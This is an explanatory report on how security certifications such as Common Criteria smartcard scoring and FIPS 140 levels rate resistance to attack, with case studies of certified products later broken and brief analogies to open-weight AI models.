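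Special samples are versions of the product that make testing easier. On an "open sample", evaluators can run their own test software or bypass some of the protections. On a sample with known secrets, they know the key, so they can check whether their measurements reveal it. The points represent how hard it would be for a real attacker to get such a sample, for example by theft or with an insider's help. Evaluators calculate the score with and without the special sample and normally use the lower total.

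The total places the product in one of five bands:

| Resistance | Points for the cheapest successful attack |
|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 |
| Basic | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 25–30 |
| High | 31 or more |

### An invented attack on a smartcard

Suppose that a developer claims High resistance for the chip in a building-access card, and that every card has its own key. An expert at the laboratory attacks the chip for three weeks with a €60,000 test bench. She uses interface documents that the developer releases only under a non-disclosure agreement, ruins four samples and extracts the key from a fifth. A proficient colleague with a similar bench could follow her instructions and extract the key from another card in three days.

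| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month | 3 | Under one week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Subtotal | | 13 | | 10 |

The colleague gets no points for knowledge because the expert's script contains everything he needs from the restricted documents. She used no special samples, so the total is 13 + 10 = 23, which is in the Enhanced-Basic band. The chip fails because a product with High resistance must not have any successful attack below 31 points. It would fail even if every other attack the laboratory tried scored 40 points.

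### The general method

The Common Criteria cover many products besides smartcards, such as operating systems and network equipment. The evaluation method for all of them, set out in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), does not separate identification from exploitation. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares this method with the one for smartcards. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips.

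Under the general method, each factor has a single score. Time is worth up to 19 points, knowledge 11, equipment 9 and expertise 8. The window of opportunity, which reflects how hard it is to get enough access to the product, is worth up to 10. The smartcard rules replace this factor with the number of samples, since an attacker who has bought a card can work on it indefinitely. Time makes up a third of the maximum score under the general method, but only about a fifth under the smartcard rules. The bands also differ, so a score of 23 does not mean the same thing under both methods.

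ENISA scores identification and exploitation separately because people who rely on certificates need to know what happens after someone publishes an attack. But the final score is the sum of the two. Suppose one attack scores 21 points for identification and 2 for exploitation, while another scores 11 and 12, so both total 23. Once the instructions are public, almost anyone could repeat the first attack, but the second would still take weeks of skilled work per card. A buyer who sees only the band would miss this difference, so publishing both subtotals would be more informative.

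### Keys shared by every card

Evaluators generally give no exploitation points when the identification phase has revealed a master key shared by all the devices, because the script already contains the key and the second attacker has nothing left to extract. If the chip in the invented example stored such a key, its identification score would still be 13, but its exploitation score would fall from 10 to 0. The chip would drop from Enhanced-Basic to no rating, even though the first attack would be just as hard.

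A developer can hardly make up for this by strengthening the chip. An attack that requires more than four months, experts in several fields, critical design information, more than 100 samples and several types of bespoke equipment gets an identification score of 6 + 7 + 6 + 3 + 7 = 29, below the 31 needed for High. It could reach 31 only with extra points, such as those for special samples, Critical+ information or a chip package that is very hard to remove. In practice, the rule pushes developers to give each card its own key. The rule would be severe for open-weight models, since every copy is identical.

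GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) shows the effect with two versions of one attack. PSA Certified is an evaluation scheme for chips in connected devices such as sensors and home appliances. In both versions, an expert spends up to a month finding a "glitch", a brief disturbance that makes the chip skip a security check, and identification scores 11 points. If the glitch reveals a key shared by the whole class of devices, a layman can attack any of them with a ready-made program, so exploitation scores only 2 points, for standard equipment, and the total is 13. Without a shared key, a proficient attacker has to repeat the glitch on each device, so exploitation scores 9 points and the total is 20.

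### Three months of testing and longer attacks

According to ENISA, testing a new chip for the highest level of vulnerability analysis should take about three person-months, and testing software on an already certified chip should take one to three. But the points table has a level for attacks that take over four months. A smartcard laboratory therefore has to estimate how long the slowest attacks would take, whereas UL's testers can spend the full 30 minutes attacking a TL-30 safe.

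Suppose that evaluators recover 4 bytes of a 16-byte key in six weeks, working at a steady rate. At that rate the whole key would take 24 weeks, or more than five months. They can stop there and score the attack as taking more than four months if their measurements give them good reason to expect each remaining byte to take as long as the first four did on average. A sample with a known key helps because they can check the 4 bytes against it.

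ENISA treats this as an exception that needs a written rationale based on analysis or measurements, not on intuition or one lucky success. If the developer challenges a sound rationale, the laboratory has to do more testing than it had planned. The extra level scores 1 point more in identification and 2 more in exploitation than "over one month". That could raise a chip from 28 points to 31, and so from Moderate to High.

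Evaluators also often estimate the exploitation score instead of repeating the whole attack on another card. The estimate is fairly reliable when the remaining work is repetitive, such as extracting the rest of a key byte by byte. It is much less reliable for predicting what a better attacker might discover, since a different method could extract the whole key in a fortnight. If three months of testing produce no successful attack, evaluators have no measured rate to extrapolate, and the High rating depends on how well they chose and carried out their attacks.

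### When an attack is "not practical"

An attack is "not practical" if it would take too long to be useful to the attacker. If any factor is rated "not practical", the attack is rated High regardless of the points from the other factors.

ENISA recommends deciding separately for each use of a card how long an attack can take and still be practical. If each card has its own key, and the operator disables that key within days of someone reporting the card lost, an attack that takes a week is not practical. If the cards contain a key for the whole system, an attacker might still profit after a year. Where evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time before operators replace a generation of cards.

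An attack can also need too many samples. For a product made in n copies, the limit for identification is 2,000 samples or

n / (1 + (log n)²),

rounded down, whichever is smaller. For exploitation, the limit is 500 samples or the same formula with a cube instead of a square. With 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. With a million cards, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply. An attack that destroys 600 cards to get one key from a million would therefore count as not practical to repeat, although a rich attacker might still consider it worthwhile if the cards were cheap and the key valuable.

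An attack may be practical only for someone who has a special sample. If the sample is not publicly available and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the relevant function on devices in the field, evaluators ignore the sample and score the attack as not practical. The developer's statement can therefore decide whether the chip passes. If the developer later changes the statement, the laboratory has to reassess the product.

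### How the catalogue and scores change

ENISA publishes a catalogue of nine kinds of attack, including opening the chip and reading its circuits, causing faults with light or voltage, and inferring a key from the chip's power consumption. Specialists from chip makers, card makers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers compiled it. Evaluators must consider every attack in the catalogue, but they carry out only the relevant ones, which they choose in agreement with the certification body. ENISA also encourages them to look for new attacks. The public catalogue gives only outlines, and certification bodies hold the detailed descriptions and examples of scoring.

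The catalogue and the price bands can be revised, since computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper. These developments can lower a chip's score even if the chip stays the same. For example, when the price of a machine falls from €210,000 to €190,000, it moves from bespoke to specialized. An attack that uses the machine in both phases then scores 2 points less in each, which could take a chip from 33 points to 29, and from High to Moderate.

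Attack techniques also lose points as they become familiar. Evaluators at first count the time and expertise that went into developing a technique, but they stop after a date that certification bodies agree on. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based version 2, then calls the attack "mature". Suppose that most of the expert's three weeks in the invented example went into developing the technique. Once it was mature, evaluators might count only a few days' work by a proficient person. The identification score would fall from 13 to 9 and the total from 23 to 19, which is Basic.

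These changes do not automatically apply to certificates already issued. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, new threats may require a reassessment of a product that has not changed. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If the product fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The label on an old safe has no comparable procedure, but buyers of certified products still depend on somebody starting the reassessment.

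### Fixed-time evaluation in PSA Certified

PSA Certified uses the smartcard points but limits the laboratory's time in advance. The European standard for this kind of evaluation, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), includes estimates of the work for each task and the skills evaluators need. Smartcard laboratories have more freedom because the three months are guidance, which they can depart from if they give the certification body their reasons.

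PSA Certified also sets numerical pass marks. A device must resist every attack worth up to 15 points for Level 2, 20 for Level 3 and 24 for Level 4. By ENISA's bands, a device that truly met these limits would have at least Basic, Enhanced-Basic or Moderate resistance, respectively. A single successful attack within the limit means failure, even if the device resists much harder ones. The invented smartcard attack, at 23 points, would be out of scope at Level 3 but would make a device fail Level 4.

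To save time, laboratories can carry out part of an attack and estimate the rest, as smartcard evaluators do, or test a different route to the same result. For example, if a cheap attack would take two months and one with custom equipment would take a week, the laboratory can carry out the faster one, but it still judges the device by the route with the lowest score. If an attack's estimated score is just above the limit, GlobalPlatform requires the laboratory to test it anyway, in case the estimate is slightly too high.

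The fixed evaluation time makes it easier to compare two devices at the same level, since both have had roughly the same scrutiny. But the points measure the effort a hypothetical attacker would need, not the effort the laboratory made. A flaw that an expert could find in two months may be well within the limit for Level 3, yet a shorter evaluation could miss it. The smartcard rules have the same gap, though three months of testing probably makes it smaller.

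The scoring is easy to get wrong. One of GlobalPlatform's examples is an attack that uses two separate glitches and takes up to a week to repeat. The example assigns 6 points to that week, but the accompanying table assigns 4, so the total should be 21 instead of 23. The attack is out of scope at Level 3 either way, but a similar mistake in an evaluation could easily change the result when the limits are only four or five points apart.

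### Judgement and public knowledge

Small differences of opinion can move a product from one band to another. In the invented example, one evaluator might think that only an expert could repeat the attack, which would raise the total by 2 points to 25 and make the chip Moderate. Another might think the original attack was simple enough for a proficient person, which would lower the total by 3 points to 20 and make the chip Basic. Both views could be reasonable, because ENISA leaves doubtful cases of expertise to the laboratory.

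Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, also argued at a Common Criteria conference that the Common Criteria lagged behind the real world. He described real attackers as experts with unlimited resources who can freely buy a product and read about it, and he thought laboratories, whose resources are limited, would find it hard to compete. At the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis, the rules at the time did not expect evaluators to know specific conference papers or university theses.

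"Unlimited" is an exaggeration, since most criminals have to consider whether an attack will be profitable. But the laboratory has a few people for a few months, while hundreds of attackers might examine a popular chip over ten years, and only one of them has to succeed.

The scheme deals with disagreements mainly through review. Evaluators give written reasons for each score, and the developer can challenge them before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. Evaluators must also score an attack as an outsider would experience it, so a laboratory cannot treat an attack as easy just because it has its own tools from an earlier evaluation. Certification bodies revise the catalogue to keep up with public knowledge. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security also calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if the last search was 30 days or more before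 the final version of its review of the laboratory's report.

These measures probably make scores more consistent, but they do less to make them correct. The developer has the clearest reason to challenge a score, and would normally want a higher one. A certification body can resist that pressure, but it cannot directly know what attackers have discovered and kept secret. Buyers cannot check much either, because the detailed attack descriptions are confidential. Publishing them in full would also help attackers.

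Evaluators also use the smartcard table for software, which raises a different problem. O'Donoghue writes that people apply the table outside its intended uses because few other methods are widely accepted. The number of samples, for example, matters little in a remote attack over the internet. He also describes an attack on the protected part of a Qualcomm phone processor that combined four vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 identification points. Adding them would give 24 to 32 points, but evaluators have to score the attack as a whole. GlobalPlatform explains that adding the points for each step would overstate the effort, because two steps of two days each still take less than a week in total.

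This rule avoids double counting, but it also limits how much credit a product gets for having several layers of defence. One expert with standard equipment, public information and a few samples can score at most 5 + 1 + 6 = 12 identification points, however many vulnerabilities the attack needs. O'Donoghue's group is working on separate levels for software attacks. A product at the lowest level would withstand basic analysis with public tools in a limited time, while one at the highest would withstand experts who know the target well, build their own tools and have significant time. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long it takes to find a vulnerability and build an attack.

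## FIPS 140 physical-security levels

The US standard FIPS 140 mostly grades which physical protections a cryptographic device has and how they respond to tampering, whereas smartcard evaluators estimate how much effort an attack takes. A bank could therefore buy a key-storage box with a high FIPS level and still not know whether a thief would need an hour or a month to get the keys out.

### What a cryptographic module protects

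A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptographic operations inside a defined boundary. It can be a single chip, a card that plugs into a server, or a program library. The boundary contains secrets such as keys, passwords and PINs, which ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard for these modules, calls critical security parameters. A thief who copies a bank's signing key can approve payments in the bank's name, and the bank may not notice, because its own copy still works.

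Thales's Luna T-Series is a line of hardware security modules that hold keys for federal systems. It has Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An accredited laboratory tests each module for its manufacturer, and the two agencies review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. The programme's web page, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), gives running totals of over 1,000 active modules and over 5,000 validated since the programme began.

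FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard, dates from 1994. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, defines four levels to cover a wide range of data, from low-value administrative records to information that protects lives, and a wide range of settings, from guarded buildings to completely unprotected places. Physical security is one of eleven areas in which a module can receive a level. The cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels, so a Level 4 device does not encrypt more strongly than a Level 1 device.

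### The four levels

The table draws on summaries by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, and in AMD's *Physical Security*, a paper from the chip maker.

| Level | Physical security | Integrity check on software and firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Any approved technique |
| 2 | Opaque covering and evidence of tampering | Digital signature or keyed authentication code |
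| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, with detection and response at covers and doors | Digital signature |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire enclosure | Digital signature |

At Level 1, the manufacturer only has to use parts of normal commercial quality, so anyone with a screwdriver may be able to open the case and touch the circuit.

Level 2 adds an opaque covering and evidence of tampering, such as a seal across the join of the case. An attacker can still open the case with a screwdriver, but doing so tears the seal. This is tamper evidence rather than tamper resistance, because the seal delays a thief by only seconds. It helps the owner only if somebody inspects it and acts, for instance by replacing the cryptographic key. With monthly inspections, a thief could use a stolen key for weeks, but the owner could still prevent further losses after discovering the theft.

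At Level 3, the case must resist attack, including attempts to probe the circuit through openings such as ventilation slots. If someone tampers with a removable cover or door, the module must detect it and immediately erase its unprotected secrets, a process known as zeroization. A safe that destroyed its contents would be useless to a jeweller, but the owner of a key can keep a backup elsewhere. The owner probably needs one anyway, because a faulty switch could erase the keys when nobody is attacking.

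A thief who cuts through the side of a Level 3 case, away from the cover, has to get through strong material but might not trigger a response. Level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure. One way to do this is to wrap the circuit in a mesh of fine wires, so that a drill from any direction breaks a wire and triggers the erasure.

Extreme temperatures and voltages can also make a device malfunction and expose its secrets. A Level 3 module must either have features that protect it in such conditions or pass tests showing that the conditions do not compromise it (atsec, 2024). A Level 4 module must have the protective features and also withstand faults that an attacker causes deliberately, such as the glitches in the PSA Certified examples.

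### FIPS 140-3 and the international standard

FIPS 140-2, from 2001, contained its own requirements. FIPS 140-3, which the Secretary of Commerce approved in March 2019, instead refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and to a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, for the tests. The notice in the Federal Register (2019) justified this on the grounds that companies now build and sell cryptographic products worldwide.

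Most of the physical requirements stayed much the same. NIST describes the major changes as limited to new requirements on "non-invasive" attacks, which extract secrets without opening the device. The rules on environmental conditions also became stricter, and seals now need unique numbers from Level 3 upwards, so that a thief can't replace a torn seal with another of the same type.

ISO/IEC published a new edition of 19790 in February 2025 that added some requirements and removed others. FIPS 140-3 states that the latest edition applies, which, read literally, would mean the new one. However, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* web page, last updated in April 2026, still names the 2012 edition, so laboratories presumably continue to test against that.

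FIPS 140-2 certificates are no longer active. NIST had announced that it would move them to its Historical List after 21 September 2026, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) described the change on that date. According to *FIPS 140-2 Expiration*, a vendor's guide, agencies should not use the Historical List to choose new products, but they may keep listed modules in existing systems. The change does not make the devices weaker, but unlike the label on a safe, the cut-off prevents buyers from relying on old tests indefinitely.

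### How a laboratory tests a claim

For each requirement, ISO/IEC 24759 lists a statement that must be true of the module, the evidence the manufacturer must supply, and instructions for the tester. NIST publishes implementation guidance to clarify how the requirements apply to particular technologies. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records new guidance on environmental testing and on reusing evidence from earlier physical tests.

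The tester must check whether someone could lift a seal over a case's screws and put it back without leaving a trace. If so, the seal provides no evidence of tampering, even if it is hard to peel off. With a hard coating, the tester must check whether someone could reach the circuit without ruining the chip, since a thief usually gains little from a ruined one.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) suggests tools for physical tests, including hobby knives, dental picks, a magnifying glass, jeweller's screwdrivers, chisels, a hammer, and a rotary tool for cutting, grinding and drilling. The list also includes a heat gun, a spray coolant and a temperature chamber, probably because glue softens when warm and some coatings become brittle when cold. Goggles and gloves are for chemical tests. A strong visible-light lamp would help testers check whether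 the covering is opaque.

A well-stocked hobby workshop would have most of these tools, apart from the chamber and the electronic instruments. UL's tool lists define the attack that a safe has withstood, whereas NIST only suggests tools for a laboratory, which can choose others, so two modules at the same level may have been tested with different tools.

FIPS 140-3 does not specify an attack time or an attacker's skill for any level. It mentions hackers, political activists and economic competitors as adversaries but does not assign them to levels. The manual lists tools but does not say how long an attack with them would take. Both NIST and ISO/IEC call the levels "qualitative".

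A certificate also covers only a particular version of a module. A company that resells a validated device in its own colours has to report the new paint or coating as a physical change. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) adds that the certificate applies only to the validated configuration. It reports a sales engineer's claim that over 90% of his company's customers who buy FIPS-enabled hardware security modules switch FIPS mode off. This is hearsay about one unnamed company, but if it's true, most of those customers use their devices in a configuration the certificate doesn't cover.

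### Grading protections instead of effort

Suppose two manufacturers each submit a module for Level 3. A thief with a rotary tool would need five minutes to cut through the wall of one case and an hour to cut through the other. Both modules erase their keys when someone opens the cover. If the laboratory considers both cases strong, both modules get Level 3, and the buyer can't tell from the rating which case is stronger. A laboratory that rates safes would time the attacks, and its ratings for the two would probably differ.

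Grading by mechanism makes more sense for these devices than for safes. Once a module has erased its keys, a thief gains nothing by working longer. The thief has to reach the keys without setting off the sensors, and success may depend more on knowledge than on time. Two laboratories are also more likely to agree on whether a door has a working switch than on how long an inventive attacker would need to bypass it.

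A working tamper switch is little evidence of how hard the switch is to bypass. An engineer who has practised on several copies of a module might find a route past a poorly designed mesh, even if the mesh covers every side. A buyer who wants to know how much effort a bypass would take needs a separate estimate, such as the attack-potential score used for smartcards.

NIST writes that the main goal in designing a secure system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The levels don't provide either figure. If a key controls $1 million, the owner can't tell from a Level 3 rating whether stealing the key would cost $10,000 or $10 million. NIST acknowledges that conformance alone does not make a module secure, and leaves the operator to judge whether the protection is sufficient.

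Testing for a FIPS 140 level may well involve attacking the enclosure, as testing for a safe rating does, because somebody has to check whether the enclosure is "strong". But a buyer can't tell from the level alone how long the enclosure held or what tools the tester used.

### Side channels

A chip's power consumption can vary slightly with the data it processes, including the bits of a secret key. An attacker who records the variation over many operations may be able to work out the key. Electromagnetic emissions and timing can leak information in the same way, and engineers call all of these leaks side channels.

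The protections at the higher levels do little against a non-invasive attack. Because the attacker doesn't open the case, no seal tears, no wire breaks and nothing triggers an erasure. According to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the security company Keyfactor, FIPS 140-2 did not require the tests for non-invasive attacks that its successor introduced. A module could therefore pass FIPS 140-2 at Level 3 or 4 and still leak its key to someone with a probe outside the case. 808bits lists EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack, among the flaws that reached customers in FIPS-validated modules.

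FIPS 140-3 made non-invasive security a separate area, with testing at the higher levels. How much this helps depends on the tests. The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 added ISO/IEC 17825, a standard for testing protection against non-invasive attacks, to its annex of approved test metrics. But NIST replaces that annex with its own document, so the addition does not by itself change what laboratories in the NIST programme have to do. A certificate can also list non-invasive security as "N/A", so buyers need to check that entry.

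Standards that grade by mechanism, like construction rules, cover only the attacks their writers had in mind. A timed test can miss attacks too, but a tester who is free to choose the method has at least some chance of finding one the writers didn't think of.

### The levels applied to a model file

NIST certifies software that has no physical protection of its own. The Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in the Go language, is certified at Level 1 overall, with physical security and non-invasive security both marked "N/A". An open-weight model is in much the same position because it is a file that runs on whatever computer the user chooses.

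The closest equivalent of Level 1 would be a competent ordinary release in a standard file format with accurate documentation. As with production-grade parts, this would indicate quality but would not stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

The digital signature, which FIPS 140-3 already uses to check software, is a fairly good equivalent of Level 2. A hospital that downloads a model from a third party could check the developer's signature and detect any change to the weights. This protects the hospital from a tampered copy, but it does little to protect the public from someone who tampers deliberately. That person knows the weights have changed and has no reason to show the file to anyone, and nobody else can inspect it after release.

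Only half of Level 3 carries over to open-weight models. Safeguards that survive some fine-tuning are comparable to a strong enclosure, because an attacker has to spend time or money to get past them. But if a developer said only that a model had such safeguards, users would know as little about the effort needed as the buyer of a Level 3 module does. They would need a measurement of that effort, something like a safe rating. The other half, detection and response, has no equivalent because a model is a file that does nothing until a program loads it, and the attacker chooses the program.

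Level 4 has no counterpart for open-weight models. A developer could try to imitate zeroization by training a model so that harmful fine-tuning would also ruin its useful abilities. But an attacker could delete the ruined copy and start again from the original download, whereas a thief who triggers zeroization loses the only copy within reach. Shipping the weights inside a sealed device that erased them when someone broke in would provide real Level 4 protection, but users could no longer copy and alter the weights freely, so the model would not be open-weight.

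## Certified products that were later broken

A certificate records that a product resisted certain attacks, so a later successful attack is a good test of how reliable the certificate was. Researchers have published successful attacks on certified payment terminals and on security chips with some of the highest Common Criteria ratings. A related attack on electronic safe locks shows what a safe's rating may not cover.

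### Payment terminals

In 2008, customers in British shops used terminals that read their bank card and took their PIN. Visa approved a terminal if it met any one of four requirements: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a bug to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or set off the detection. These requirements are close to a resistance rating because they name the asset and set an attack budget in money and time.

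In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied two of the most widely used PIN entry terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each. Visa had approved both. The Ingenico had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association. That evaluation required the terminal to detect or respond to PIN-tapping devices.

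Neither terminal met any of Visa's four requirements. Card details and PINs passed unencrypted between the card and the terminal, and the researchers tapped that connection with a paper clip on one model and a needle on the other, which took minutes with practice. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson say in their question-and-answer page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, that the equipment for recording and analysing the data was worth a couple of hundred pounds. A thief could then make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. For a BBC programme, the researchers tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN.

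Most of the tamper protection worked as designed, but it mainly protected the banks' secrets and left the customer's PIN exposed. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening and a mesh that detected drilling, and both models protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well. An inspector who only checked that the Ingenico's switch and mesh worked could have missed the exposed PIN.

A survey of payment terminals, apparently from about 2005, had already described the same classes of vulnerability and included thanks to Ingenico engineers for their help.

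The researchers sent their findings to the companies and authorities in November 2007. APACS replied that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It refused to revoke its approval of the Ingenico or take the terminals out of service. It also called known cases of tampering minimal, although defendants in two criminal trials at the time were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. Visa did not answer.

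GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain, gave a different explanation, saying that the Ingenico had only been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, not "certified". A laboratory had tested it, but no certification body had reviewed the work. APACS had itself approved the terminal, based on a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. Few buyers would have noticed the difference, especially as the official list of certified products was titled "List of evaluated products".

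### The ROCA flaw in Infineon's keys

An RSA key, which people use to sign and encrypt data, depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product can be public because working out the primes from it normally takes far too long. Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, supplied a software library that generated these primes.

In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that the library chose the primes from far too small a pool. For a 512-bit key, each prime should have been one of about 2^256 possibilities, but the library could produce only about 2^99. This made it practical to work out some private keys from the public key alone, without touching the device. They estimated the worst-case cost on rented computers:

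| Key length | Time on one two-core machine | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 38 minutes | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 32 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 46 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 9 × 10^24 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4,096 bits | 418 million years | $366 billion |

On average, an attack would cost half as much. The work is easy to divide among machines, so 1,000 of them could break a 2,048-bit key in about 17 days for the same total price. The researchers confirmed the times for the two shortest key lengths on real keys and extrapolated the others. The library built its primes differently for different key lengths, so a 1,280-bit key was harder to break than a 2,048-bit one.

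Devices with FIPS 140-2 validation used the library, as did devices with Common Criteria certificates at EAL 5+. An EAL, or evaluation assurance level, indicates how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product. The flaw dated from 2012 or earlier and went unreported for at least five years. Nemec and colleagues estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. In a sample covering about 10% of Estonian cardholders, more than half of the ordinary citizens' identity cards had vulnerable keys, all 2,048 bits long.

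Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began replacing their digital certificates, which link a key to a citizen, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). These are separate from the chip's security certificate. Officials reported no evidence of identity theft. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates and guidance, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the disclosure page of the researchers' group. It is less clear what happened to the chips' security certificates, but Infineon's chips continued to receive new ones after 2017.

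### EUCLEAK

Infineon's code also had an older flaw, which became public only in September 2024. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the time a chip took for one step of a digital signature varied with the secret numbers involved. He could recover the signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, a method known as a side-channel attack. He demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to online accounts. With the signing key, an attacker can clone the device for one account.

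The flaw had existed for about 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips and code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The evaluations of trusted platform modules, the chips that help computers start up securely, were at the moderate level (AVA_VAN.4), and the rest were at the high level (AVA_VAN.5).

Roche worked on the attack over two years, with long breaks. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. A better oscilloscope added about €30,000, but he was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. Someone repeating the attack would need the device for a few minutes, plus time to open the case. The computation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche thought more engineering could reduce this to less than an hour. The attacker would also need the victim's password if the account required one, and would have to repackage the device to avoid suspicion.

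This is well short of high resistance under ENISA's current points table for smartcards. Suppose an expert needs more than a month and specialized equipment to find the attack, and a proficient person with similar equipment can repeat it within a day. The attack then scores 13 points for identification and 9 for exploitation, for a total of 22. That is in the Enhanced-Basic band, while High starts at 31. This is a rough estimate, but more generous assumptions about time and expertise would probably still leave the score below 31.

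In April 2024, Roche informed Infineon, the German and French certification bodies, and the manufacturers of the devices he had tested. Infineon told him in July that it had a working patch. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's code with its own and released the new version in May. But owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so the older devices remain vulnerable.

According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German certification body, the BSI, later issued three new certificates for trusted platform modules with updated software and was still analysing other products. The BSI said that the German identity card was not vulnerable, that some products could receive updates, and that others might need "risk management". This presumably means that owners keep using these products and try to limit the damage.

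### Electronic safe locks

Omo and Rowley found two ways to open electronic safes with Securam ProLogic locks, and presented their research in *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025. At least eight brands of safe use these locks, according to Wired's *Hackers Went Looking for a Backdoor in High-Security Safes*. The more widespread flaw was in a feature that lets locksmiths open a safe, and exploiting it, unlike the other, required no special hardware. Repeating the attack cost almost nothing and, according to the article's headline, took seconds.

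It is unclear what certificate, if any, covered these locks, or how long the flaw had existed. The safe's own rating would not have helped much, for the reason Blaze gave about mechanical locks.

Researchers had also been attacking such locks for years. Omo and Rowley's list of earlier work includes two items from 2016, a study of another Securam lock and a DEF CON 24 talk on side-channel attacks on high-security electronic safe locks. Omo and Rowley told Securam about their findings in spring 2024, but according to Schneier, legal threats kept them from publishing until the following year, so owners had no public warning in the meantime.

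### Why the ratings failed

Somebody badly misjudged the effort needed to attack the terminals. Because the laboratory reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators considered the tap and overestimated its difficulty or never thought of it. Drimer and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. A manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so it will naturally prefer one that is cheap and lenient. Certification bodies are supposed to prevent this, but they appeared never to have taken away a laboratory's licence.

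The requirements may also have been impossible to meet. The researchers described a thin circuit, hidden in the card slot, that would bypass all the tamper protection, though they had not built one. They doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could protect the connection to the card. Cards that could encrypt the PIN would have avoided much of the problem, but they cost perhaps $1 more each, or about $70 million across 70 million accounts. The banks therefore had a financial reason to assume that the terminal could protect the PIN.

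The safe locks show how a weakness can be missed when each test covers only part of a product. A test of the door and walls reveals little about an electronic lock, and a separate test of the lock might not cover a feature intended for locksmiths. The terminals had a similar problem. An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the parts of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that their designers had no guidance on how the parts contributed to the product's overall security.

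ROCA and EUCLEAK each affected many products because those products used Infineon's library. Developers had good reasons to use it, since it was convenient and included protections against known attacks. Writing their own would have taken more work and could have introduced other mistakes. Some large card manufacturers do write their own, so not every product with an Infineon chip was vulnerable.

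The 80 evaluations probably included far fewer than 80 independent searches for flaws in this code, because evaluators who test software on a certified chip can usually build on the chip's earlier evaluation.

EUCLEAK is the attack most likely to have used a method unknown at the time of testing. Roche knew of no previous side-channel attack on the algorithm it targeted, and a 2020 research paper had said the algorithm was considered safe. But evaluators had long known that secrets can leak through timing, and Roche was surprised to see timing variation in such a sensitive step. Evaluators could have treated that variation as a warning without knowing how to exploit it.

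ROCA is harder to excuse in this way because, although the attack was new, anyone who could read the source code could in principle have noticed that the pool of primes was too small. It is unclear who could. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification, but Roche writes that evaluation laboratories have access to the source code. Perhaps the laboratory that tested the chip saw the code, but those that tested products built on it did not.

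Certification rules may also have contributed to the flaw. FIPS 140-2 required primes with a property that makes certain older attacks harder, which gives developers one reason to construct primes from smaller components instead of testing random numbers. Nemec and colleagues thought Infineon's method was most likely meant to save time, so the rule may have played no part.

### In defence of certification

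A certificate covers only the attacks that evaluators knew and considered relevant at a certain date, so an attack invented later does not make it false. This is a reasonable defence of the certificates in the EUCLEAK case and a weaker one in the ROCA case. It is hardly a defence for the terminals, because tapping an unencrypted wire was already a known attack in 2008.

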